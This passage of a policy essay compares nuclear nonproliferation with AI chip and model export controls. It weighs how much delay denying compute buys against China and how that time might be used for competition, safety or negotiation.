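The closest nuclear parallel to rented compute may be the imported reactor fuel that gave Washington leverage over Taiwan. The parallel is inexact because nobody could use a foreign centrifuge plant remotely, but Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad also depend on access that Washington can threaten to cut off. Now that the United States has restricted such rentals, it may lose some of that leverage as Chinese companies look for alternatives.

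Copying a trained model gives a thief more than stealing a bomb design does. Pakistan still had to enrich uranium after A.Q. Khan stole the centrifuge plans. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are the finished product, and anyone who has them can copy them without limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it implausible that AI companies could protect their weights from a superpower. Some developers also publish their weights, and *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's in July 2026.

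Whoever has the weights still needs chips to run the model. Supporters of controls argue, in a summary by ICLE, a policy research center, that China would struggle to use advanced AI on a large scale even if it developed or copied the best models. But chip controls help much less against a terrorist group that needs only a few copies of a model than against a country that wants to run millions, which weakens the argument for controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The United States has begun to address this gap by controlling models as well as chips. In 2026 it restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

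China is also better at using technology than most of the governments that nuclear suppliers refused to supply. Montgomery uses the term "absorption capacity" for the money, organization and ability to experiment that a country needs to adopt a technology. Pakistan, Iran and Libya had little of it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union also fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. China, by contrast, builds on the restricted technology it obtains.

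In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. That lead is longer than any plausible estimate of what chip controls have achieved so far, but Mountain was judging his own program and did not estimate how much of the lead came from the controls. Shortly afterward the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

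### A first bomb and a moving frontier

Delaying a nuclear weapons program postpones a single event. A state has no bomb until it has enough fissile material and a working design, and its position changes greatly once it has one, even a crude, old-fashioned one. In AI, a country that is seven months behind already has models it can use in its economy and army, and the leader's models keep improving.

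The same cut in supply therefore affects nuclear programs and AI developers very differently. Suppose a nuclear program needs 20 units of material for a bomb and can make 10 a year, so it finishes in two years. If denial cuts production by 90 percent, it needs twenty years and has no bomb until then. By the lag formula, an AI developer that loses 90 percent of its compute would fall only about 13 months behind if better methods keep doubling the value of that compute each year. The lag is much shorter because the developer's compute keeps growing. The developer also has usable models throughout.

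The difference is smaller than this example suggests, because a government can benefit from being close to building a bomb. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that governments had to negotiate the lines between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses, which the technology did not settle. Governments could likewise agree on limits for AI, such as a cap on training compute, though they would need to revise the cap as algorithms improved.

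Denial can also last longer for AI chips because the best chips keep improving, so those a state already has fall behind. By contrast, plutonium-239, the plutonium isotope mainly used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that gets enough of it once can keep its bomb. The uranium that Khan said China gave Pakistan may have been enough in a single delivery.

Chips lose their relative value quickly. Suppose a country has a tenth as much compute as its rival and can get no more, while the rival's compute doubles every year. After two years, the country has a fortieth as much as its rival. A smuggled shipment therefore helps for a few years at most, and developers who want to stay near the frontier have to keep smuggling. Suppliers also have to keep refusing to sell, which is hard if their alliance weakens or their governments change.

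The importance of a lag of several months depends largely on whether AI, like nuclear weapons, has a threshold. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. In that case, a rival that arrives seven months late might never catch up. If AI's value keeps growing gradually, a seven-month lead would help in trade and military planning but would be unlikely to decide the outcome.

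In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race would be dangerous if governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Supporters who justify a chip policy by promising such an advantage could encourage that belief in Beijing.

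### What the time is for

Supporters of delay have proposed several uses for it:

- **Staying ahead.** Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of the Chip Security Act, a bill to make companies verify where their chips are, as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. Companies could also use the time to win customers.
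- **Slowing down.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow itself down. In the same essay he asked Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports.
- **Negotiating.** According to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026), Amodei also urged talks with China like those that limited nuclear arms.
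- **Building defenses.** Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry more resilient to attack, which would take time.

These uses compete with each other, because a country gains extra time for safety research only by slowing down, which gives up part of its lead. If American developers were seven months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers continued as before, the lead would last 14 months. If chip controls accounted for three of the seven months, they would provide six of the 14. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

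Saving all the safety work for the end would also be risky. Hatz reviews a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for research on safety and control.

Experts disagree about whether a slower AI race is safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Delaying China addresses his concern only if American developers use their lead to be more careful instead of racing one another just as hard.

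Denying technology to a rival may also make negotiation harder. Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Washington could still use chip controls to bargain for an agreement, but only if it is willing to relax them.

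The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. The case for controls that ICLE summarizes is based on the expectation that transformative AI will arrive within two to three years, before China can make enough good chips of its own. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that if superintelligence is far off, controls mostly cost American companies sales and help their Chinese competitors. The argument is reasonable, but the advances of 2026 contradict its premise that AI progress had leveled off.

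Nuclear suppliers sometimes benefited from delay without planning to, as when governments changed in South Korea and Romania. That kind of luck is unlikely during a delay of several months, so governments and companies that want to use the delay for safety or diplomacy need to have plans ready beforehand.
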